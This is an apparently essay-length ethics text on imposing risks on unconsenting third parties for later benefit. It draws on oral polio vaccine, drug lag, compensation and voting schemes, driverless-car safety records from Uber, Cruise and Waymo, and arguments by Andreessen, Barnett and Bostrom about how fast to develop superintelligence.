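Oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus. It is cheap, needs no injection and is good at stopping infection in the gut, from which polio spreads. Very occasionally the virus regains its strength and paralyses the child who swallowed it or someone the child infects. In the United States this happened about once for every 750,000 first doses. About a third of the victims in the 1980s and early 1990s were healthy people who had caught the virus from someone who had been vaccinated.

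Wild polio paralyses about 1 in 200 of the people it infects. A child is therefore safer with the vaccine if the chance of catching polio without it is above about 1 in 3,750. The chance is well above that for every child in a country with regular epidemics, but it was almost certainly lower for American children after 1979, when wild polio stopped spreading in the United States. For the next twenty years, the vaccine caused nearly all the polio in the country, about eight cases a year.

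American children benefited from universal vaccination, because polio would have returned if vaccination had stopped. But an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot cause polio, could have protected them too. American doctors switched to it in stages between 1997 and 2000. An American child paralysed by the oral vaccine in 1990 has a stronger complaint than an Indian child paralysed by it that year, because the Indian child stood to gain far more from it. The injected vaccine was also too expensive, and too weak at stopping transmission, to replace the oral one in India.

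The oral polio vaccine has helped cut the number of people paralysed by wild polio from about 350,000 in 1988 to about 100 in 2024. But where few children have been vaccinated, the weakened virus in the vaccine can spread from child to child until it becomes dangerous again. In 2020 the wild virus paralysed 140 children, while strains descended from the vaccine paralysed more than 1,000, many of whom had never had the oral vaccine. If wild polio disappears, countries can stop using the oral vaccine, and later children will face neither the wild virus nor the strains that descend from the vaccine.

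Withdrawing part of the vaccine was also dangerous. In 2016 health officials around the world removed one of its three strains, type 2, because the wild form of that type had been eradicated. Children born afterwards had little protection against type 2, and leftover vaccine virus spread among them. By 2024 it had paralysed more than 3,300 children.

### Does the argument about drug lag apply to third parties?

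For some decades after 1962, slow drug approval probably caused more American deaths than it prevented, and delay in these cases causes deaths too. But critics of slow drug approval can also point out that patients choose to take a new drug and may get better because of it. The harm is mostly confined to people who take the drug, the company can withdraw it, and trials have shown roughly what it does.

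| Person at risk | Chooses the risk | May gain | Harm is bounded | Risk ends on withdrawal | Trial data exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on a new drug | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For new patients | Yes |
| Neighbour of a Zika volunteer | No | Slightly, from a vaccine | Not if it spreads | Not if it has spread | Little |
| Relative of a pig-kidney recipient | Not necessarily | Through the recipient | No known limit | Not if a virus has spread | Very little |
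| Boy given rubella vaccine | Parents choose | Yes, while rubella circulates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child given oral polio vaccine | Parents choose | Yes, while polio circulates | No, the virus can spread | Not always | Yes |
| Child who catches the vaccine virus | No | From less wild polio | No | Not always | On the vaccine, less on its spread |

Choice and personal gain matter most, because they let a patient weigh the risk against the benefit within one life. If a dying patient would rather take the drug than wait, nobody has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. That comparison is necessary for the neighbour of a Zika volunteer, and the number of patients who died waiting doesn't justify exposing the neighbour to danger. Vaccination is easier to defend, since a child who runs the risk usually also gains from the practice, even if a parent makes the choice.

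The drug-lag arithmetic becomes unreliable when the possible harm has no limit. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 babies, and the injuries stopped soon after companies withdrew it. HIV has killed more than 40 million people. If approving pig kidneys a year sooner saved 5,000 lives, an added 1 in 8,000 chance of a virus as deadly as HIV would cancel the gain. A trial with a few dozen patients could not detect a chance that small, though the true chance may be far lower.

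The million people in the invented case did not choose their risk and do not stand to gain. The other features depend on the technology. Officials might be able to switch it off, and a trial could show early whether it was poisoning people. But no short trial could show that it would save 40 others in twenty years, so the government would have evidence about the harm long before it had comparable evidence about the benefit.

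## Can compensation, fair sharing or a vote make the risk acceptable?

A government that wants to go ahead with the invented policy could pay the million people it endangers, make sure they benefit from risks other people run, or put the policy to a vote. None of these would make the technology safer, but each might help the government justify the risk to the million people who bear it.

### Paying for the risk or for the harm

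The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of $14.2 million for each expected death. At that rate, the government could pay each of the million people $142 beforehand, or pay $14.2 million for each person who dies. Either scheme would cost about $142 million, or $1.42 each from 100 million taxpayers.

Paying people beforehand can turn a net loser into someone who gains on balance. Someone who would willingly run the risk for $100, for example, comes out ahead with $142. But $142 is an average. Someone who would want $1,000 is still a net loser, and officials who pay everyone the same amount without asking don't know who that is. Even if an official guesses correctly that you would take the $142, you still haven't been allowed to decide. In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm compares this with voting. A voter who has read only one candidate's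 policies may prefer that candidate, but this doesn't entitle anyone else to cast her vote.

Compensation paid afterwards goes to the people who are harmed. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a version of the flight-path case in which Jeb, the Amish farmer, loses an arm to the debris instead of being killed. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a 1 in a million chance of such an injury. One scheme pays everyone 50 cents in advance. The other pays $500,000 after the accident to each of the ten or so people who are injured, which Endörfer assumes would fully make up for the loss. He thinks it would be callous to give Jeb 50 cents and tell him after the accident that nobody owes him anything more. Yet the schemes are equally good on the ex ante view, because a 1 in a million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents. If the advance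 payment rose to $1, it would be the better scheme on that view.

Defenders of the ex ante view can answer that most people dislike gambling and would prefer the guarantee. Endörfer replies that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds, and that no contributor would have to lose much if many people contributed. But paying $10,000 to each of ten million people would take $100 billion, or $1,000 from each of 100 million taxpayers, who could reasonably prefer to pay five cents each for the guarantee. A smaller advance payment might be enough, but the guarantee is usually a cheaper way to give cautious people what they want.

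Neither scheme works well when the harm is death, because, as Endörfer accepts, no payment can make up for it. An advance payment of $142 is trivial compared with what the victims lose. The later payment goes to their relatives and does nothing for the person who died, though it can replace a parent's income, which is a good reason to make it.

Sometimes nobody knows whom to pay. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, compares three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes an otherwise rare liver cancer, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and no one can tell which five patients would otherwise have stayed well. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A company that promised to pay its victims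 would probably pay nothing for the third chemical. If the invented technology kills by causing heart attacks, no one will be able to tell its ten victims from the 100,000 or so of the million who would die of heart disease anyway. Paying everyone beforehand avoids the need to identify the victims.

Payment afterwards also depends on the payer having the money. Suppose the technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all one million people at once. The claims would come to $14.2 trillion, and a company worth $1 billion could pay less than a hundredth of 1% of them. Since the company can't lose more than it has, its own expected loss is only $10,000, while the expected loss to the people at risk is $142 million. The threat of paying compensation therefore gives it almost no reason to be careful. Insurance would help only as far as insurers could pay. If the disaster would also kill the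 company's owners, the insurers and the judges, a promise to pay afterwards is worthless. Money paid in advance would reach people before the disaster, but they couldn't use whatever they hadn't spent by then.

*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (Hayenhjelm, 2018) explores a stricter rule for such cases. On one version, it is wrong to risk destroying a whole kind of thing for good, since nobody could ever repair that harm. On another, it is wrong to risk more damage than people could realistically repair. The first version would forbid risking the extinction of a species, but apparently not ten deaths.

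Hayenhjelm also argues that payment can right a wrong only if it expresses regret and an intention not to do the same again. A bully who hurts someone every week and always pays in full is treating the payment as a price. Similarly, a government that budgets for ten deaths and goes ahead can't sincerely apologise for deaths it has already decided to accept. She does accept a more modest use of compensation. If everyone agrees to a nuclear power station, extra money for the people who live beside it can even out the burden. She suggests that the government may also have to make sure later policies don't expose the same people again, to show that it regrets burdening them.

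### Taking turns

Hansson's own criterion for acceptable risk is a more general version of this idea. He starts from the right not to be exposed to risk and asks when others may override it. If a benefit to anyone were enough, the right would give people very little protection. If each risk had to benefit the person who bears it, nearly all traffic would have to stop, since I gain nothing when a stranger drives through my town. But if the stranger may drive, so may I, and we both gain from the arrangement. People can exchange different kinds of risk in the same way. You might live beside a factory whose product you never use, while somebody who does use it lives beside a factory that makes something you need.

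Hansson therefore considers allowing a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But this would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final criterion also requires the system to be equitable, so that each person at risk gets a fair share of the advantages. In his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that such a system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. This matters for a pollutant that does most harm to people who are already ill.

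The invented policy shows how such a system could work. In a country of 100 million, it gives each person a 1 in 5 million chance of being saved, but it also exposes a million of them to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Those million people are more likely to be killed by the policy than saved by it. Now suppose the government adopts a hundred such policies, and a different million people bear the risk each time. Over the whole series, each person runs a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and gets a 2 in 100,000 chance of being saved, so everyone is more likely to be saved than killed.

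Suppose instead that the same million people bear the risk every time, perhaps because they live on the cheapest land. Each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and the same 2 in 100,000 chance of being saved, so they are fifty times as likely to be killed as saved. The series is still expected to cause 1,000 deaths and save 2,000 lives, so anyone who looks only at totals will see no difference between the two arrangements.

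Choosing people by lot alone would not prevent this. With a hundred separate draws, about 8 million people would be chosen three or more times and would lose more than they gained. The government would have to keep records and excuse anyone already chosen twice. That would be much harder with real risks, which vary in size and often overlap.

Even when everyone takes a turn bearing the risk, each person's gain is only an expected one. Someone killed by the first policy gets nothing from the other ninety-nine. An eighty-year-old will miss most of the later benefits, though she may have gained from risks that other people faced when she was young.

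A government could also abuse the lifetime account. Most people gain so much from roads, power stations and modern medicine that officials could impose one losing gamble after another and still truthfully say that everyone was better off overall. The million could answer that they would be even better off without this policy. Hansson's demand for a fair share supports their objection if other people never have to bear a similar risk, but he calls his criterion preliminary and doesn't define a fair share.

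Spreading a risk more evenly can also lead to more deaths. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The one person who can repair the leak would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could refuse to send the repairman, although releasing the gas would kill ten people on average. Many people would accept some extra deaths to avoid sending someone to an almost certain death, but about nine is a lot, and the neighbours haven't agreed to the risk either.

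Endörfer discusses an article on fair risk sharing by Yunmeng Cai, a contractualist who wants victims to be guaranteed enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable level. This guarantee spreads part of the loss from the unlucky few to everyone who contributes. It would help Jeb even if he lost his arm in the first accident, whereas a promise that other people will take later turns would not. Cai adds that the guarantee would relieve the fear of everyone at risk. Endörfer agrees that people should have the guarantee but doubts that Cai's ex ante view can support it. He points out that very small risks cause little fear, which a small extra payment beforehand could make up for.

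### Voting on someone else's risk

A national vote can approve the invented policy by 99 million to 1 million even if everyone at risk votes against it. In *Authority Equality and Democracy*, Marmor observes that few things become good only because most people want them. He finds it puzzling that the way a population happens to divide should make a decision legitimate.

Some people answer that a law can bind people who never consented to it if the constitution has adequate procedures for keeping laws just, even though those procedures sometimes fail. Liberty Matters' *Consent, Legitimacy, and Risk* (2016) discusses this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority describes a related instrumentalist theory, on which a government's authority is legitimate insofar as it makes people fulfil duties they already have. If this theory is right, a vote can't create a duty to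 bear the risk. The legislature would have to show that the million already had one, perhaps because they had benefited from risks others took for them.

A vote is better evidence that a risk is reasonable when the voters face it themselves. Legislators who set a speed limit, for example, drive on the same roads as everyone else. If only the million vote on the invented policy, and 600,000 of them accept it in return for $142 each, the offer is probably reasonable. But the other 400,000 still face a risk they voted against, with four deaths expected among them. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, notes that it is hard to say what counts as consent when opinions are divided. Overruling a minority is easier to defend if its members often win other votes than if they always lose.

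A government could instead ask several towns how much they would want to be paid to accept the risk, and choose the one that asks for the least. Residents would have a real say, but the poorest town would probably ask for the least, so repeated auctions could leave the same town with one danger after another.

Other philosophers ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position in society. The economist John Harsanyi imagined that each of them had an equal chance of being anyone. They would then choose the best average result, and so accept the invented policy. John Rawls thought they would try to make the worst position as good as possible. His approach gives little guidance here, because if the technology works, some people die whether or not the government adopts it. In his encyclopedia entry, Hansson doubts that such thought experiments tell us much about risks in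 existing societies, where people know who they are and where they live.

Children can't vote, so parents and legislators have to decide for them, as trustees. A trustee may accept a risk for a child who stands to gain, as parents do when they have a child vaccinated against a spreading disease. If a fifth of the million are children, two of the ten expected deaths are children's, and a legislature that gets children nothing in return is not acting in their interests. But children would be easier to include in the benefit than most other groups, since nearly all of them will still be alive in twenty years.

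Foreigners raise a different problem, because no one in the legislature represents them. *Voice and Vote*, a thesis on democratic legitimacy, examines two principles for deciding who should have a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone whom the decision binds. The Marshall Islanders had a claim under both, since the United States governed them and tested bombs near them, but they could only petition the United Nations. People downwind of a factory in a neighbouring country have a claim only under the all-affected principle.

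If the factory endangers people in another country, their own government could negotiate for them, and could presumably accept any risk it might rightly permit at home. Without such an agreement, the vote in the factory's country gives no authority to endanger them, and that country's government needs another justification. If a danger reached every country, requiring each government's agreement would bring back the problem of vetoes, though with about two hundred possible vetoes instead of a million.

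### Conditions on any risky policy

People who disagree about payment and voting can still agree on much of what a government should do before and after it imposes a risk.

A project that puts people at risk should use the least risky means available. Anyone who counts expected lives wants fewer deaths, and Cai holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at a lower one. The theories differ over how much to spend on reducing risk. Suppose a filter would halve the risk for $100 million. It would save five expected lives, worth $71 million at the official figure, so a cost-benefit analyst would reject the filter. An ex ante contractualist would require it, because they would compare a taxpayer who loses $1 with a risk-bearer who avoids a danger valued at $71.

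It should also start small and be able to stop. Suppose officials begin with 100,000 people and expect one death. If the true risk is ten times their estimate, there is a 97% chance of at least five deaths, compared with less than a 1 in 200 chance if the estimate is right. If they stopped there, about ten people would die instead of a hundred. Those who judge by expected benefit favour this approach because early evidence improves later decisions. Contractualists like Frick, who ask for a justification at every stage, would require officials to stop once they could no longer justify the risk to the next group. Hayenhjelm's rule about repair supports choosing reversible steps. But starting small does not protect against deaths that nobody can trace to the technology or a disaster that happens all at once, and it makes patients wait longer for the benefit.

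Someone other than the policy's promoters should check the evidence of benefit. Without discounting, the invented policy is expected to save more lives than it takes if its chance of success is above 25%, so people who judge by totals need an honest estimate of that chance. Ex ante contractualists need one too, because each patient's complaint gets weaker as the chance falls. Hansson's right against risk sets a stricter standard because it puts the burden of proof on the government, and an untested guess of 30% would hardly meet that burden.

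Finally, whoever imposes the risk should be liable for the harm. The ex post view gives victims the strongest claim to payment, while economists favour liability because companies that expect to pay take more care. But being willing to pay doesn't make every risk permissible. Endörfer points out that nobody may fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, even if they fully compensate the victim. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a regulator has to require precautions beforehand when a disaster could cost more than that.

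## What do driverless cars show about accepting risk now for safety later?

Driverless cars are a form of AI already in use on public roads, so researchers can count the people they hurt and estimate how many people human drivers would have hurt over the same distance. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers bear part of the risk, and nobody asks for their consent. Driverless car companies promise fewer deaths in the coming years.

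The promise of safer roads supports two different arguments. If a driverless car is already safer than the human driver it replaces, a pedestrian's risk falls today. She consented to neither the car nor the human driver, and she gains from the change. If the car is more dangerous than a human driver but will improve with use, she bears extra risk now so that people who cross the road later will be safer.

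Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving. For five years they are twice as dangerous as human drivers, causing 10 extra deaths a year. After that they are half as dangerous and prevent 5 deaths a year. The policy breaks even 15 years after release and saves lives on balance from then on, so someone who judges by long-run totals would approve of it. But anyone who dies or moves away within those 15 years has faced more added risk than they gained in later safety. If the cars had been 10% safer from the first day, they would have saved only one life a year at first, but nobody would have had to accept a higher risk for someone else's benefit, as long as everyone shared in the reduction.

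### The case against waiting

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for estimating American road deaths with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used it to compare releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 possible futures they examined.

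| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives over 30 years than releasing them later in every scenario RAND modeled, and over 15 years in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The husband of RAND researcher Nidhi Kalra, who worked on the study, ran a driverless vehicle company at the time, though RAND states that he had no influence on the work.

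Cars that are only 10% safer save few lives at first. If they had done 5% of the driving in 2016, when more than 37,000 people died on American roads, they would have saved about 185 lives. Most of the 1.1 million lives are saved in later decades, when much better cars have replaced most human drivers.

The result therefore depends most on how developers improve the cars. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers need a large public fleet, a strict standard could keep the cars off the market for twenty years, and because people replace their cars slowly, the delay would lead to more deaths long after it ended. But if developers could reach 90% in five years with test fleets and simulations, waiting would delay the cars by only those five years, when hardly anyone would have owned one anyway. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement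 without widespread use was implausible. Their model can't settle the matter, because the user has to enter the pace of improvement and adoption.

Neither of them proposed releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. But Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that someone who looks only at the long run could accept more deaths at first to speed up development. They call this a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. A German government ethics commission ruled it out in 2017 by saying that officials should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to do less harm than human drivers.

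### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a driverless car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Uber had not programmed it to recognise and react to jaywalkers, Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents. The Volvo's own automatic brakes were off, and the board put most of the blame on Uber, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

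Koopman and Widen note that this death came after far fewer miles than human drivers would be expected to cover before a death. A single death is weak evidence of how dangerous the fleet was. But even someone who thinks future safety can justify present danger should condemn the test, because Uber could have learned as much with automatic emergency braking switched on and with software that expected people to cross outside a crosswalk.

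In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because officials concluded that the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that the dragging probably made her injuries worse, and that the Uber and Cruise crashes reduced public confidence so much that both programmes shut down.

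Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right time for release was somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Releasing a car too early can therefore reduce the total number of lives that driverless cars eventually save, which is a reason for caution even if only that total matters.

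### Waymo's record

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
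|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

The intervals, calculated here from the counts, allow for chance but not for errors in the human figures. Even at the low end of the interval, the cars had 85% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. In 2025, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in these crashes after 56.7 million miles. The estimate hardly changed as the total distance grew almost fivefold.

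Deaths are too rare for a comparison of this kind. Koopman and Widen give the American rate as about one death per 74 million miles, or about four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were twice as safe, we would expect two deaths, but four could easily occur by chance. It also matters whether researchers consider fault. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A comparison that ignores fault would include his death, and a few such cases could decide the result.

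Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while driverless car companies have had to report even scrapes. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test, 68% fewer than human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

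The results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though there were few crashes to count. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The gap is probably partly because the two studies counted different types of crash. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous, while the IIHS researchers used an average for the whole urban area.

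### Which human drivers?

The average safety record for human drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep, and many old cars. Koopman and Widen imagine a company that fits its cars with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many deaths, and then adds a computer driver that causes some deaths, but fewer than the braking prevents. The company could truthfully say that its cars are safer than average, even though the same cars would be safer with people driving them.

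There is good evidence that Waymo did not put people at greater risk now for the sake of safety later. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

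Chen and Shladover (2024), summarised in the same paper, compared Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco with that of Uber drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder because there are no good public figures for how far they drive. How a Waymo trip changes the risk to pedestrians depends on what it replaces. If the passenger would have driven home drunk, a comparison with the average driver understates Waymo's benefit. If a careful taxi driver would have made the trip, the benefit is smaller. If the passenger would have taken the train, the trip adds a little danger to the street. But at Waymo's injury rates, its cars would cause more injuries overall only if they drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

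An average can also hide a group that does worse. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report recommending that no category of road user face more danger, even if total harm falls. In Waymo's data, injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but the published comparisons don't list children or wheelchair users separately. Teoh and colleagues mention that federal investigators recently opened an inquiry into a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

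### Safer already or safer through use?

The evidence now supports the argument that Waymo's cars are already safer than human drivers on ordinary city streets. They reduce the danger to a typical pedestrian there, so a contractualist who judges by prospects can justify the cars to her even if she doesn't care about future road users. If a city kept out a fleet that would have replaced 10 million miles of human driving a year, it could expect about 31 more injury crashes each year, two of them serious. Like the better estimates for drug lag, this estimate of the harm from delay is based on a product that already exists.

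The case for releasing dangerous cars so that they can improve is much weaker. An earlier study, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in about 70 seconds. After years of supervised driving and simulation, Waymo had passed RAND's 75% standard, at least for injuries, while its fleet was still small. Waymo's cars therefore improved greatly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves had thought implausible.

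Learning through use also raises the objection that people are being used as a means. A car that already drives well would carry its passengers just as well on an empty street. But a car that has to learn how to avoid pedestrians needs pedestrians to practise on, so the company can't say that their exposure to risk is only a side effect.

Some risk of this kind is hard to avoid, because nobody can prove from road data that a car is safe before it has driven on roads. Waymo tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation only predicts how the car will perform on roads, and bystanders could be hurt if the prediction is wrong. A company can limit the danger by starting with a few cars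 and trained supervisors. This works because one crash hurts only a few people and engineers can learn from it. Defenders of faster work on superintelligence can't assume the same about its failures.

Waymo's record also can't justify another company's cars. Other companies don't publish how many miles their cars drive without a human, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, but a fleet that crashed ten times as often could have the same mix. A regulator could fix this by requiring every company to report those miles.

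Even Waymo's figures leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo's cars also stay on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Koopman and Widen worry about failures that affect many cars at once, since every car in a fleet runs the same software. A faulty update or a large power cut could cause dozens of crashes in a day, and the record of separate crashes over 271 million miles would give little warning of it. Whenever Waymo moves onto a new kind of road or installs a major update, it again asks bystanders to rely on a forecast until its cars have driven enough miles to test that forecast.

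## How is the argument used to justify faster AI development?

Some supporters of faster AI extend the argument from road deaths, which driverless cars could prevent, to deaths from disease. They say advanced AI could cure disease in general, so people who slow it down are to blame for the deaths of patients it would have saved. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths which a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

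Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the manifesto as an example of a free-market politics in which democratic government is an obstacle to innovation. He argues that promises about AI keep attracting money partly because they are set too far in the future for anyone to check. This difficulty is a good reason to ask for evidence, but people who want AI to slow down have made similar forecasts.

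A writer for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, argued that if AI could do the work of top medical researchers, the world could go from tens of thousands of them to the equivalent of hundreds of millions. A cancer cure that might have come in 2200 could then come within years. About 150,000 people die every day, and the writer thought faster AI might be the best hope for grandparents in their nineties. The writer still wanted AI to slow down because the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high.

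Others put the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Both figures include deaths from all causes. A day's delay would cause that many deaths only if AI would eventually prevent all such deaths and if losing a day now would make the cures arrive a day later. The people who would die because of the delay are those who die just before the cures arrive, not those who die today.

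Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He described the dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but thought that stopping AI or slowing it substantially wasn't feasible.

Matthew Barnett, who compared a forced slowdown to a gunman stopping a surgeon, uses forecasts like these to argue for faster AI development. He thinks we should judge AI by its effects over the next few decades, because nobody can predict its effects over billions of years. Experts disagree even about what a housing policy will do over twenty years. He also argues that an AI able to exterminate humanity would have to be capable enough to cure ageing, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should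 take the benefit seriously too.

Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. The arithmetic supports both choices. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk by ten points prevents 820 million expected deaths, compared with 62 million deaths during a year of waiting. Cutting it by one point prevents 82 million expected deaths, compared with 620 million deaths during a decade. Even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year, a year's delay would break even by cutting the risk by about three-quarters of a point.

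Barnett favours faster AI development because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and doubts that a delay would reduce it by even the small amount needed to justify waiting. He argues that pausing would do little, since technologies such as aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use. But a superintelligence failure, unlike a car crash, might leave no survivors to learn from it.

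### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher formerly at Oxford, has written about what is lost through delay for more than twenty years. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) listed an end to ageing and disease among the advances a superintelligence would probably make quickly. But he also gave the best-known argument for putting safety first.

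Bostrom (2003) concluded in *Astronomical waste* that utilitarians should prioritise safety over speed in technological development. With very advanced technology, the part of the universe that people could reach might support an enormous number of happy lives. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, but extinction would lose all of them. If civilisation could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk would be as bad as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom thought that people who hold a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of his conclusion.

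Barnett objects that AI differs from an asteroid because an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might build a thriving civilisation of its own. This would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but the universe would not be empty. The objection depends on whether such an AI would have experiences that matter morally, which nobody knows. It also won't persuade anyone who wants humanity itself to continue.

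Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what would be best for people who are already alive. In the earlier argument, safety was so important because of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Leaving them out makes the harm from waiting much harder to dismiss.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Without the operation, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it will add years of healthier life. Similarly, people alive today will all die without some radical advance in medicine, so refusing superintelligence isn't safe for them either.

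The simplest version of Bostrom's model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, he assumes everyone dies immediately.

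If the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. A risk threshold is the highest probability of disaster at which a gamble still improves a given person's expected outcome, so on these assumptions the average person's risk threshold is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the threshold would be about 33%.

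Bostrom calls his estimate of a 1,400-year lifespan conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But no treatment has yet stopped people from ageing. He repeated the estimate in November 2026 while stressing that it was hypothetical and lacked clinical evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026).

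The threshold also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year reflects only impatience, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying. The table applies this rate, along with some of his other adjustments, to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Years left after a successful launch | Adjustment | Risk threshold |
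|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | None | 97% |
| 1,400 | Mild risk aversion | 93% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 | 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 60 | None | 33% |
| 60 | 3% discount rate | 15% |

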